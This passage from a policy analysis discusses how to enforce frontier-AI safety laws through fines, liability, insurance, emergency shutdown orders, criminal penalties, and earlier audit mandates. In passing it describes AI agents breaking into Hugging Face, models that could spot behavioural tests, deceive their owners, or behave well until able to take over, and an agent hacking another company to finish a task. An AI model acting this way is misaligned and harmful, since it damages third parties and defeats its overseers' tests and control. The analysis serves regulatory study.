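An authority that can stop the violation quickly doesn't need such a large fine. If a court ordered the model offline after ten days, the developer would have gained only about $167 million, and a fine of $333 million would deter it. But the developer also needs a reason to obey the order, since each day of early release is worth about $16.7 million to it. The FRONTIER Act's $10 million daily penalty for defying an emergency order is less than that, while the Kill Switch Act's $20 million is more. Deterrence under the FRONTIER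 Act would probably have to come from its prison sentences, which might work rather well because a company can't go to prison in an executive's place, though it can pay the executive's fine.

### Fixed sums and shares of revenue

Fixed maximum fines are harder on small companies than on large ones. If a company has a 50% chance of being fined for a violation, a $1 million maximum deters violations that gain it up to $500,000. A fine that size might matter to a small research lab, but the audit laws deliberately exclude small labs.

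A fine set as a share of revenue adjusts automatically if gains also grow with revenue. In the worked example, the gain was 1 percent of yearly revenue. At the same rate, a developer with $2 billion in revenue would gain $20 million, and deterring it would take a $40 million fine. A fine of 3 percent of its revenue would be $60 million.

But gains don't always follow revenue. A start-up with hardly any sales could raise billions from investors by releasing an impressive model early, and its maximum fine in the EU would be €15 million. A conglomerate with $400 billion in revenue, most of it from advertising or shopping, could be fined $12 billion over a model that earned it very little. The EU's approach is too lenient on the start-up and possibly too harsh on the conglomerate, though the Commission can fine the conglomerate less than the maximum.

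The EU uses revenue from the preceding financial year, which could matter for fast-growing AI developers. If "preceding" meant the year before the violation, a developer whose revenue had jumped from $10 billion to $50 billion would face a maximum of only $300 million. In EU competition law, the same phrase refers to the year before the authority's decision. On that reading, a slow investigation of a growing company would raise the maximum.

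American legislators could combine the two approaches by allowing a fine equal to the highest of a fixed sum, a share of revenue and a multiple of the company's gain. The fixed sum would cover start-ups, and the multiple would cover cases where the gain had little to do with revenue. But proving a gain requires guessing what the company would have earned if it had obeyed the rule, and the company's economists would give a low estimate of the gain.

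### Reasons to keep fines modest

Authorities sometimes punish the wrong company. Suppose an innocent developer has a probability e of being fined by mistake. Complying then has an expected cost of eF, so the deterrence condition becomes

F ≥ g / (p − e).

In the worked example, a 5 percent chance of a mistaken fine raises the necessary fine from $1 billion to $1.11 billion, and each honest developer can expect to lose about $56 million. Mistaken fines therefore weaken deterrence and hurt companies that did nothing wrong. If p fell to 10 percent and e stayed at 5 percent, the fine would have to be $10 billion, and an honest developer's expected loss would equal the gain from cheating.

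Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude from their model that society should generally prefer more detection and milder penalties. A private company that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations would prefer severe penalties and few checks, because checks cost it money. A government with a tight budget might be tempted to do the same. Because developers pay for mandatory audits, the state can raise the chance of detection without hiring hundreds of inspectors.

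Developers also need to know what the law requires, and undefined terms such as Illinois's "substantially complied" can make that unclear. If a wrong guess could cost $1 billion, a cautious company might delay a useful, safe model for months while its lawyers debated what the law meant. Legislators could address this problem without keeping every fine small by reserving the largest fines for violations that are intentional or continue after a warning. The EU's fault standard partly does this.

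Another argument for small fines is that the risk to their reputation already gives developers some reason to comply. If being caught would cost the developer $400 million in lost customers, a $600 million fine would be enough in the worked example. A developer that sells to banks and hospitals may have much more to lose. But reputation only deters a violation if customers would find out about it and care. They may care less about a skipped bioweapons test than about a service that keeps crashing, because the danger falls mostly on other people. Concern for reputation also didn't prevent the misconduct at Arthur Andersen or Volkswagen.

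Very high fines for small violations can do harm. A developer that already faces the maximum for filing a document late has no financial reason to avoid something worse. High fines also give developers more reason not to test, unless the law requires testing. These are good reasons to have a wide range of penalties, with small fines for small violations, but they don't justify a maximum of $1 million for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

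The Illinois law may still influence developers, because the embarrassment of publishing a bad audit report could hurt a company far more than the fine. But that deterrence comes from publicity, and the developer decides what to redact from the report.

### A model of audits, fines and safety spending

Besides deciding whether to skip a safeguard, companies decide how much to spend on safety in general. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this spending decision mathematically. In the model, one company provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. The provider first chooses how much safety training to pay for and then negotiates its fees. Each business can add its own safety training before competing for customers. Accidents, such as bad legal advice from a chatbot, cost the businesses money,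 and more training makes accidents rarer.

Without regulation, the businesses tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants an advantage over its rivals. The provider may spend too little, because its training makes every customer's product safer but it receives only part of that value in fees.

Tsoy then adds an audit that forces the provider to reach a minimum level of safety training. The businesses respond by doing less of their own. As an invented example, suppose each business wants 100 units of effective training in total. If the provider supplies 40, each business adds 60. If the audit forces the provider up to 70, each business adds only 30 and the total is still 100. The audit raises total safety only if it requires more than 100 units from the provider. A lower requirement can still save money, because one provider does work that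 several businesses would otherwise repeat.

Fines for accidents work through the cost of an accident. When the businesses are doing some of the training, their desired total is proportional to

b^(1/(1+β)),

where b measures how costly accidents are to them and β how quickly accidents fall as training increases. If β is 1, quadrupling b doubles the amount of training and halves the number of accidents, so each further reduction requires a proportionally larger fine. Fines and strict audits also reduce profits in the model, and may slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies for safety training avoid that problem but cost the government money.

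Legislators can't use these results to decide how large a fine should be, because Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, meaning that the government has designed a proper audit, backed it with large enough fines and paid a fixed administrative cost. The Illinois and FRONTIER Act maximums probably don't meet those conditions. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks, and the main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. The more useful lesson for audit laws is that companies further down the supply chain may take less care when they know that someone has audited the provider.

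### Did large EU fines change conduct?

European regulators have years of experience with turnover-based fines. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover. The maximum is 6 percent under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and 10 percent under the Digital Markets Act, which covers the largest "gatekeeper" companies.

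Many companies changed their behaviour before anyone fined them under the GDPR. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside technology firms more than 27,000 popular websites used. In the week after the law took effect, the websites' use of these firms fell by 15 percent for EU visitors. Overall use had recovered by the end of 2018, but use of advertising firms, which regulators watched most closely, stayed lower. The maximum fine was the same for every group, so the difference suggests that the chance of punishment mattered more than the size of the fine.

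Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, changed more slowly. In January 2023 Ireland's data regulator fined it €390 million for showing people personalised advertising without a valid legal basis. Meta switched to a different legal justification and kept the advertising. Norway then banned the practice, and in August began fining Meta 1 million kroner a day, about $100,000, which was less than half a minute of its revenue. Meta said it would start asking users for consent, but kept the advertising running in the meantime. In November, after European regulators had extended Norway's ban to the whole region, Meta gave users a choice between consenting and paying for a subscription. The Commission decided that this choice broke the Digital Markets Act and fined Meta €200 million in April 2025. Meta agreed to offer EU users an option with less personalised advertising from January 2026, three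 years after the Irish fine.

A bigger fine had even less effect. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States and ordered it to stop. Two months later, before Meta had to comply, a new agreement between the EU and the US gave it a legal way to continue.

Apple responded faster when its fine came with a deadline. In April 2025 the European Commission fined it €500 million for preventing app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. That was about 0.15 percent of Apple's yearly revenue, far below the 10 percent maximum. But the Commission also gave Apple about 60 days to comply, after which it could impose further penalties of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily turnover, roughly $50 million, for each day of delay. Apple changed its terms as the deadline arrived, although it added new fees and appealed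 the fine.

TikTok backed down without being fined. In April 2024 the European Commission threatened to suspend a feature of the TikTok Lite app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok switched the feature off in the EU within days and promised in August never to bring it back. The feature was new and probably not worth much, so it was easy to give up.

Apple and TikTok moved quickly when they faced a specific demand, a short deadline and a growing cost of refusing, while Meta absorbed large one-off fines for years as it tried one legal argument after another. These cases don't show how the companies would have behaved under lower maximums, and each company had other reasons to change.

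The FRONTIER Act's daily penalties follow the more successful pattern, but $1 million a day is about a fiftieth of what Apple risked. Copying the EU's daily formula wouldn't be enough in the worked example either. Five percent of average daily turnover would be about $6.8 million for a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, but the early release is worth $16.7 million a day. The penalty would have to be about 12 percent of daily turnover to match that.

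## Covering harm larger than the developer can pay for

Most of the worked examples of fines involved a developer that could pay. But a company can't lose more than it has, and some disasters that worry legislators would cost more than any company is worth. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it couldn't pay a court's judgment in full.

### How limited assets weaken deterrence

In "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986), the economist Steven Shavell worked out how this affects the care that companies take. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, h the harm an accident causes and y the company's assets. A company that must pay for any harm it causes will choose x to minimise

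x + p(x) × min(h, y).

If y is smaller than h, the company behaves as though an accident would cost only y, so it spends too little on care.

Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets has a model with a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss this year. The expected loss is $100 million, but the developer's share is only $1 million, because the developer can't lose more than its $100 billion. A $20 million safeguard that halved the risk would reduce the total expected loss by $50 million, but the developer's share by only $500,000. A developer that considers only money won't pay for the safeguard. Raising the damages or the fine makes no difference, because anything above $100 billion goes unpaid.

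Shavell found that a fault standard works somewhat better, since a careful company then owes nothing. If a court would treat the lack of the safeguard as negligence, buying it would save the developer the whole $1 million, which is still far less than $20 million.

Unlimited liability doesn't ensure that a company can pay for the harm it causes. Before the Fukushima nuclear disaster, Japanese law set no limit on the liability of the plant's owner, TEPCO, and also required it to carry 120 billion yen of financial cover. By 2023 the government put the cost of the disaster at 23.4 trillion yen (roughly $150 billion), almost 200 times the required cover. TEPCO couldn't pay, so the state lent it the money and took control of the company.

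A developer's inability to pay for the full harm only undermines penalties imposed after the harm. Legislators can instead fine a company for skipping a safeguard, before any harm occurs, and that fine can be small enough to pay. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue can pay the $1 billion fine that deterred a 30-day early release, for example. But legislators have to know which safeguard to require.

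### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor at Touro Law, doubts that governments know this yet. He wants to rely more on liability because it makes the companies, which have most of the expertise, figure out how to be safe. He explained the idea in a podcast interview with Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*.

Weil calls some harms "practically non-compensable". Nobody can sue after human extinction, or after a disaster that stops the courts from working. A company that killed a million people would go bankrupt and leave most of the damages unpaid. He would therefore charge companies for these risks earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that could easily have gone much worse. The victim would receive ordinary compensation, plus punitive damages that reflect the risk of the larger disaster.

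In the example above, the 1-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss is an expected loss of $100 million. If a related near miss has a 1 percent chance of happening, the court must add $10 billion to the award, because 1 percent of $10 billion is $100 million. More generally, if p is the chance of the catastrophe, L the loss and q the chance of the near miss, the extra award is

pL / q.

The developer now has a reason to buy the $20 million safeguard if it also halves the chance of the near miss, because that would cut expected punitive damages from $100 million to $50 million.

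A near miss counts as related if a company's steps to prevent it would also reduce the larger risk. Weil would assign more of the punitive damages to cases where this connection is strong. An agent that hacks another company to finish a task would probably qualify, but a chatbot that gives bad tax advice wouldn't.

Juries would have to estimate p after hearing experts who disagreed. Weil isn't very worried about this, because a company deciding whether to take a risk responds to the award it expects, so juries can be inaccurate as long as they don't lean in one direction. The jury would have to estimate the risk that the developer should have seen when it released the model. (With hindsight the chance of the larger disaster is zero, since it didn't happen.)

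American law doesn't currently allow most of this. Weil notes that punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and that the Constitution limits how large they can be relative to ordinary damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above nine times the ordinary damages would be acceptable. If the near miss did $2 million of damage, the limit would be about $18 million, less than 0.2% of the $10 billion that Weil's method requires.

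The near-miss award also has to be one that the developer can pay, or the original problem comes back. With assets of y, this requires

q / p ≥ L / y.

If a developer has $100 billion and could cause a $10 trillion loss, L/y is 100, so near misses have to be at least 100 times as likely as the catastrophe. In the example they are 1,000 times as likely. Weil accepts that his scheme fails for disasters that come without warning. If a model behaved perfectly until it was able to take over, there would be no earlier lawsuit, and the developer would never pay for the risk.

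The risk of extinction is even harder to cover. Weil describes a hypothetical system with a 0.01 percent chance of killing a million people and a 0.0001 percent chance of killing everyone. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure US agencies use, the expected loss is $1 billion from the first risk and $80 billion from the second. If the near miss again had a 1 percent chance of happening, the award would be $8.1 trillion, which no developer could pay.

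Developers might also prevent the near misses that serve as warnings without reducing the catastrophic risk. Suppose a $5 million patch would do this. The developer would spend $5 million to avoid an expected $100 million in punitive damages, and everyone else would lose the warning. Weil's test for related harms is supposed to prevent this, but courts can apply it only if a case reaches them, and the patch ensures that none does. An auditor with access to the developer's records might notice that the developer had stopped the near misses without fixing their cause.

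Even after a near miss, the victim may not sue. Slabe (2026) points out in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that Hugging Face responded to the break-in by forming a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage. That made commercial sense for a smaller company that depends on the wider industry. The break-in is otherwise close to an ideal case for Weil. METR and Redwood Research found that around 700 agents took part in the attack, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot". A possible $10 billion award would have given Hugging Face a much stronger reason to sue, or to settle for a very large sum.

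The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a cruder version in which juries wouldn't have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. A court would multiply ordinary damages by a fixed factor for each warning sign, such as an AI that improves itself or deceives its owner. With a factor of 4 and five warning signs, damages of $2 million would rise to about $2 billion. The legislature would have to choose the signs and the factor, and might choose badly, but developers would at least know the formula in advance.

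### Making insurers price the risk

Shavell also noticed that a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy liability insurance, since much of the premium would cover losses the company would never have to pay. A government can require the company to buy a policy anyway. The insurer then examines the developer, estimates the risk and charges a yearly premium. The developer pays this even if no accident has happened, and can lower it by becoming safer.

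Compulsory insurance works if the insurer can see how careful the developer is. If it can't, the insurance can make things worse, because a fully insured company no longer has even its own assets at stake. Audits could give the insurer that information.

Insurance would be most useful for disasters of moderate size. Suppose a start-up with $1 billion in assets has a 1-in-500 chance of causing a $10 billion loss. Without insurance, its own expected loss is $2 million. With a compulsory $10 billion policy, the fair premium equals the full expected harm of $20 million, so the start-up has ten times as much reason to reduce the risk.

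Weil told Filan that current policies tend to pay at most around $10 billion, which Filan calculated would cover about 1,000 deaths. For the 1-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, the fair premium on such a policy is $100,000 a year, and the $20 million safeguard would reduce it by $50,000. The policy limit caps the insurer's losses, just as the developer's losses are capped by its assets. The insurer also wouldn't lower the premium for a safeguard that turned a $1 trillion disaster into a $20 billion one, since it would pay $10 billion either way.

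If insurers set the premium too low, developers take too much risk, and a large claim may bankrupt the insurer and leave victims unpaid. If they set it too high, careful developers may have to close. Insurers have no past AI catastrophes to learn from, so one could undercharge for twenty years while looking very profitable. The same model may also run in thousands of businesses, so one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once.

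Weil would combine insurance with his punitive damages. Courts would start with a low limit on what counts as insurable, which a developer could raise by showing that it had bought more insurance. If it bought a $100 billion policy, only the risk of harms above that amount would count toward punitive damages. He used a limit of $1 trillion in his paper but calls the right figure an open question.

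### Paying whoever proves the offence

Hanson has a more radical idea for law enforcement in general, which he calls fine-insured bounties. For AI, it could work like this:

1. Legislators define an offence, such as hiding a critical incident, and set the fine.
2. Every developer has to hold insurance that would pay the fine in full.
3. Anyone who proves in court that a developer committed the offence receives the fine.
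4. The insurer, which would have to pay, can demand inspections or safer practices as a condition of cover.

If an employee of Larkspur, the invented developer, knew that staff had stopped reading agent sessions, she could earn $50 million by proving it. She wouldn't need the Attorney General to take an interest, and wouldn't have to worry much about losing her job. The insurer would know this too, and would probably check the sessions itself before selling the policy.

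Legislators would set the fine and insurers would set the premium. If the fine is too low, nobody will investigate, and if it is too high, people may fabricate evidence, steal confidential files or wait for a small violation to grow before reporting it. These insurers would learn from their mistakes faster than insurers of catastrophes, because hidden incidents and skipped tests happen more often than disasters. A court has to be able to tell whether the offence occurred, so bounties would suit broken promises and false reports much better than claims that a model is too dangerous.

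### Capital requirements

Banks have to fund themselves partly with their shareholders' money, called capital, so that they can absorb losses without failing. Regulators require more capital for riskier assets. Peter Chatwell, who used to work in banking, would rather adapt this rule for AI labs than fine them. He argues that labs wouldn't set aside money for fines that might never come, because doing so would lower their return on equity, the profit they earn on shareholders' money. A capital rule would force all of them to set money aside.

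Suppose a regulator examines a developer's models and tells it to keep $5 billion in government bonds. If investors expect a 10 percent return and the bonds pay 4 percent, holding them costs the developer $300 million a year. If the developer then makes its models safer and the regulator lowers the requirement to $3 billion, the developer saves $120 million a year. As with insurance, the developer has a reason to improve before anything goes wrong, and money is available to pay for the harm if something does.

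Here the regulator prices the risk, and it can set the price too low, as bank regulators did before the 2008 crisis. International rules required only a fifth as much capital for top-rated mortgage securities as for ordinary business loans. Banks bought huge amounts of these securities and lost far more than the rules had allowed for. If an AI regulator based its requirement on behavioural tests, developers would have a similar reason to build models that did well on the tests, including models that could tell when they were being tested.

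The rule would also have to say who gets the money. A bank's capital protects its depositors and other creditors, but an AI developer's lenders would compete with its victims for it unless the law put the victims first. Governments couldn't count the developer's own shares or data centres towards the required capital, because both would lose value after a disaster.

Chatwell has suggested that regulators instead charge the businesses that use AI models for the risk of misalignment. Developers would then have to compete on alignment as well as on intelligence and price. Customers would need much better public information than they have now, since two tests of the same model can give very different cheating rates.

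### How nuclear power shares the cost

The American nuclear power industry has the longest experience of insuring against disasters its companies couldn't pay for. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage, and in 2024 extended it until the end of 2065.

The Act creates two layers of cover. Each site carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, paid in yearly instalments of at most about $25 million. With roughly 95 reactors, this second layer comes to $15.8 billion and the total to $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing above that, and Congress has promised only to consider what further help to provide.

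The pool has never had to pay. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million, all from the first layer. A disaster as expensive as Fukushima would use up the whole $16.3 billion and leave about 90 percent of the cost uncovered.

Critics are right that the cap subsidizes a very rich owner, because it relieves the owner of part of the risk it creates. But a utility worth $10 billion could never have paid for a $150 billion disaster, and for such an owner the Act increases the money available to victims from $10 billion to $16.3 billion. Victims also don't have to prove fault after a serious accident.

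The pool gives each owner a reason to care about the others' safety. The industry had a more urgent reason in 1979, when it feared that another accident at any plant would end nuclear power altogether. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. About every two years, INPO inspects each plant with a team that includes staff from other companies' plants. It rates plants from 1, the best, to 5, and shares the ratings with the companies' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know its rating. The ratings also affect premiums at NEIL, the industry's mutual insurer for damage to the plants, so a better rating saves an owner money every year even without an accident.

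INPO keeps its reports confidential, which probably makes plant staff more candid but leaves the public unable to judge the inspections. It also had the support of a regulator that could shut plants down. At Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had privately criticised the management for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the top executives left.

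An AI pool would have far fewer members. If it had six, each would have to promise about $2.6 billion to match the nuclear pool's $15.8 billion. The largest could afford that, but the total would still be less than 0.2 percent of a $10 trillion loss. INPO might be the more useful part to copy, though copying it would be harder in AI. When the utilities founded INPO, most of them sold electricity in separate territories and had few valuable secrets, whereas an AI developer would be letting its direct rivals look at its best models. A permanent staff with no one on loan from a competitor could do the inspections instead.

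Peer pressure also works only if each company believes a rival's disaster would hurt it too. The Hugging Face break-in led to investigations of several AI companies, so developers may be starting to believe this.

### Orders to stop a model

Governments can also order a company to stop. An order doesn't depend on the company's assets, and it can come before the harm. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders against models that pose an "imminent catastrophic risk." These orders could cover a whole model or only some uses, such as letting agents work without supervision.

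An IVO, one of the licensed assessors in the bill, would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary if it decided that a model posed such a risk. The Secretary would normally give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem first, but could skip this if there was no time. For an order served on March 1, the timetable would be:

1. By March 11, the developer can ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order.
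2. If the developer asks on the last day, the Secretary has to decide by April 10. A hearing officer whom the Secretary appoints may run the hearing.
3. The provisional order lapses on April 15, after 45 days, unless the Secretary has issued a final order with written findings.
4. A final order issued on April 10 lapses on July 9. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with new findings each time.

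The developer couldn't challenge the provisional order in court until the Secretary issued a final one, except by claiming that the law or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. A federal court in Washington could overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would normally stay in force during the case. The developer could also ask the Secretary at any time to lift the order, and would get an answer within 14 days.

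The order would cover modified versions of the model and, unless the Secretary decided otherwise, later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped them get around it. It wouldn't bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights, so for an open-weight model it might come too late.

A valuable model may earn more in a day than the $10 million daily penalty for defying an order, so the court's power to issue an injunction matters more than the penalty. Normally someone who wants an injunction has to show that money couldn't repair the harm. Under the bill, the US Attorney General would only have to show that the developer had violated the order or was about to, and the court would then have to order the developer to comply. Criminal penalties for willful violations include prison and fines of up to $1 million.

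The power may be broader than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is any foreseeable and material risk of a listed disaster. Under a literal reading, the Secretary could act whenever such a risk exists now, even if the disaster might be years away. A court might well read "imminent" more narrowly.

Fathom, which supports the bill, evidently reads the power narrowly, since it wants the government to have tools for making companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The power does seem to fall short of that, because a court can enforce only the duties the bill creates, and fixing what an IVO criticises isn't explicitly one of them.

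According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised bans and informal pressure, but if the Secretary refused to act, no one else in the federal government could restrict a model on that ground.

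The AI Kill Switch Act, the rival bill, would also require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Broadband Breakfast explains that it covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. This is a strange gap, because the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which began during a test and involved an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act's orders could cover both development and internal use.

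### Criminal liability

If a person had done what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, prosecutors could have charged them with several crimes. But an AI system isn't a legal person, and a company usually commits a crime only through a human who had a guilty mind. American law generally holds a company responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their jobs and for its benefit, while English law generally requires a senior manager to have committed the crime. Neither approach works when no human intended the act.

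Slabe proposes a new corporate offence to cover this. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold, and that the company developed the system and deployed it, even if only internally. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. This resembles a British law of 2023, under which a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Slabe points to the American case of TD Bank, which pleaded guilty in 2024 over its failure to maintain adequate controls against money laundering.

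The law professor Mihailis Diamantis would instead treat an AI system as the company's employee, so that existing law applied. Slabe objects that a company's safeguards would then not affect its guilt, and that a court would have to infer a guilty mind from a pattern of harmful behaviour. He has some sympathy for Weil's strict liability in civil cases, but rejects strict liability in criminal ones. He argues that convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express, and might discourage useful work.

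Unlike an award of damages, a conviction could allow a court to put the company on probation, make it build a compliance programme under supervision, or have it withdraw a model. At trial, the court would also examine the company's safeguards in public. Slabe expects convictions to be rare and thinks the main benefit would be a change in how the industry treats risk.

But this offence, like damages, applies only after harm has occurred. The damage at Hugging Face was contained, so even this case might fall below the threshold. After a catastrophe, convicting a bankrupt company would have little effect, but an executive can serve a prison sentence whether or not they can pay a fine. Slabe worked on Australian workplace manslaughter laws under which company officers can face up to 25 years in prison if their negligence kills a worker. A similar offence might let courts punish AI executives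 whose company cannot pay damages, unless the disaster also destroyed the courts.

### Should orders replace fines for irreversible risks?

The main argument for relying on orders is that an irreversible disaster happens only once, so the developer can't learn from the penalty, and nobody can compensate the victims of extinction. In a 1984 paper comparing liability with safety regulation, Shavell concluded that regulation has the advantage when companies couldn't pay for the harm or might escape a lawsuit. Both conditions apply to a developer that causes such a disaster.

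The stakes can also justify suspending a model on fairly weak evidence. Suppose a model brings $20 billion in benefits a year, so a 45-day suspension costs about $2.5 billion. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion, the suspension is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of disaster by more than about 1 in 4,000.

That calculation also shows the danger of giving one official this power. No one can reliably tell a 1-in-4,000 chance from a 1-in-40,000 chance, and at 1 in 40,000 the same suspension would cost ten times what it saved. An official could pick a high estimate for a company they disliked or a low one for a company they were close to. The developer could not make an ordinary appeal to a court for up to 45 days. Shavell's comparison also favours liability when companies understand the risk better than the regulator does, which is Weil's main reason for wanting liability.

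Orders also depend on someone telling the government about the danger. A developer that expects a bad test result to shut down its best model has a strong reason not to run the test. Fines for skipping tests or hiding incidents can counter that, and because the government can impose them before a disaster happens, they can be small enough for a developer to pay. The government should therefore use orders to control whether a dangerous model keeps running, and fines to help it get the information it needs to make that decision.

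Congress could make the two work together by adding a step between a critical assessment and an emergency. If an IVO found the developer's response inadequate, the Under Secretary could set a deadline for the correction and impose a daily penalty if the developer missed it. The developer could appeal to a court. The Secretary would then need the 45-day power less often.

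## What earlier audit mandates achieved for algorithms and aircraft

No developer has yet been audited under a frontier-AI law, so the best evidence of how such audits might turn out comes from other industries. New York City requires audits of hiring software, and the EU requires audits of the largest online platforms. Under an older arrangement, the US aviation regulator lets aircraft makers' own employees do much of the checking.

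### New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers in New York City from using certain software to score or rank job applicants unless an independent auditor has checked it for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit on their website and tell applicants that they use the software.

The auditor calculates the rate at which the software selects people from each group, then divides each rate by the highest one. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city sets no minimum, and its guidance says employers don't have to act on the results, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on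 AI Use*.

Few employers posted audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found 18 reports and 13 notices.

Outsiders can't tell whether the 95 percent of these employers that posted no audit were breaking the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters weigh the score and the interview equally is exempt, so two employers can use identical software and have different duties. An employer that hasn't posted an audit may not use such software, may have decided that its use is exempt, or may be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied,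 and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

Employers also have a good reason not to publish their audits. At $1,500 a day, a violation costs at most $547,500 a year, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone win a discrimination case worth much more. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published audits therefore probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

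A larger collection gives a less flattering picture. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits by 11 auditors. In 53 percent of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. (An audit usually contains many ratios, so this doesn't contradict the earlier finding that most ratios were above 0.8.)

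Some of the audits were nearly worthless. At least one auditor invented applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results had nothing to do with the software. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose software selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. If it also rejected 40 applicants whose sex nobody recorded, and all 40 were women, it selected 45 of 140 women and the true ratio is 0.64. Gerchick and colleagues repeated this worst-case calculation for the published audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28 percent when they assumed that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of races and sexes as the others.

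The rules didn't prevent this because they let the auditor decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. Most employers also rent the software from a vendor, so they and their auditors usually can't see how it works.

The city's enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the responsible city agency's enforcement "ineffective". Three quarters of test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Agency staff had checked 32 posted audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The agency knew that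 it lacked technical expertise but often didn't ask the city's technology office for help, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It now has a more aggressive commissioner and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), a survey of the agency's recent work, describes a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash but doesn't mention any penalty under Local Law 144.

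The law may still have changed some behaviour. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York, and *Null Compliance* suggests that the law's main benefit may be to make employers consider what their tools do. But the researchers couldn't determine whether discrimination had gone up or down. Illinois has instead banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, which is the kind of minimum standard New York City left out. Connecticut borrowed from the city's law but requires notices to applicants instead of bias audits.

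Frontier-AI laws have a milder version of the coverage problem, because developers count their own computing operations. Legislators could fix this by requiring every company that spends heavily on AI to file a signed statement of how many operations its largest training run used, even if the run is below the threshold. A company that filed nothing would then be in violation, and one that filed a false figure could be penalized.

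### The EU's audits of online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year they must assess the "systemic risks" their services create, such as the spread of illegal products, and take steps to reduce them. Each service must also pay for a yearly independent audit under Article 37. The auditor rates compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and must recommend fixes for any rating other than "positive". The company can decline a recommendation if it publishes its reasons.

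EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the Big Four accounting firms, did 17 of the first 19 audits under the Digital Services Act (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. Holistic AI also produced roughly a fifth of the New York hiring reports. Many of the accounting firms already had business relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act’s first risk assessments*.

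Almost every service failed. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative reports out of 19 in the first year, including "qualified" ones, in which the auditor objects only to particular points. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure, apparently because it treats two services as having no overall opinion:

| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
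|---|---|---|
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% (16 of 19) | 83% (19 of 23) |
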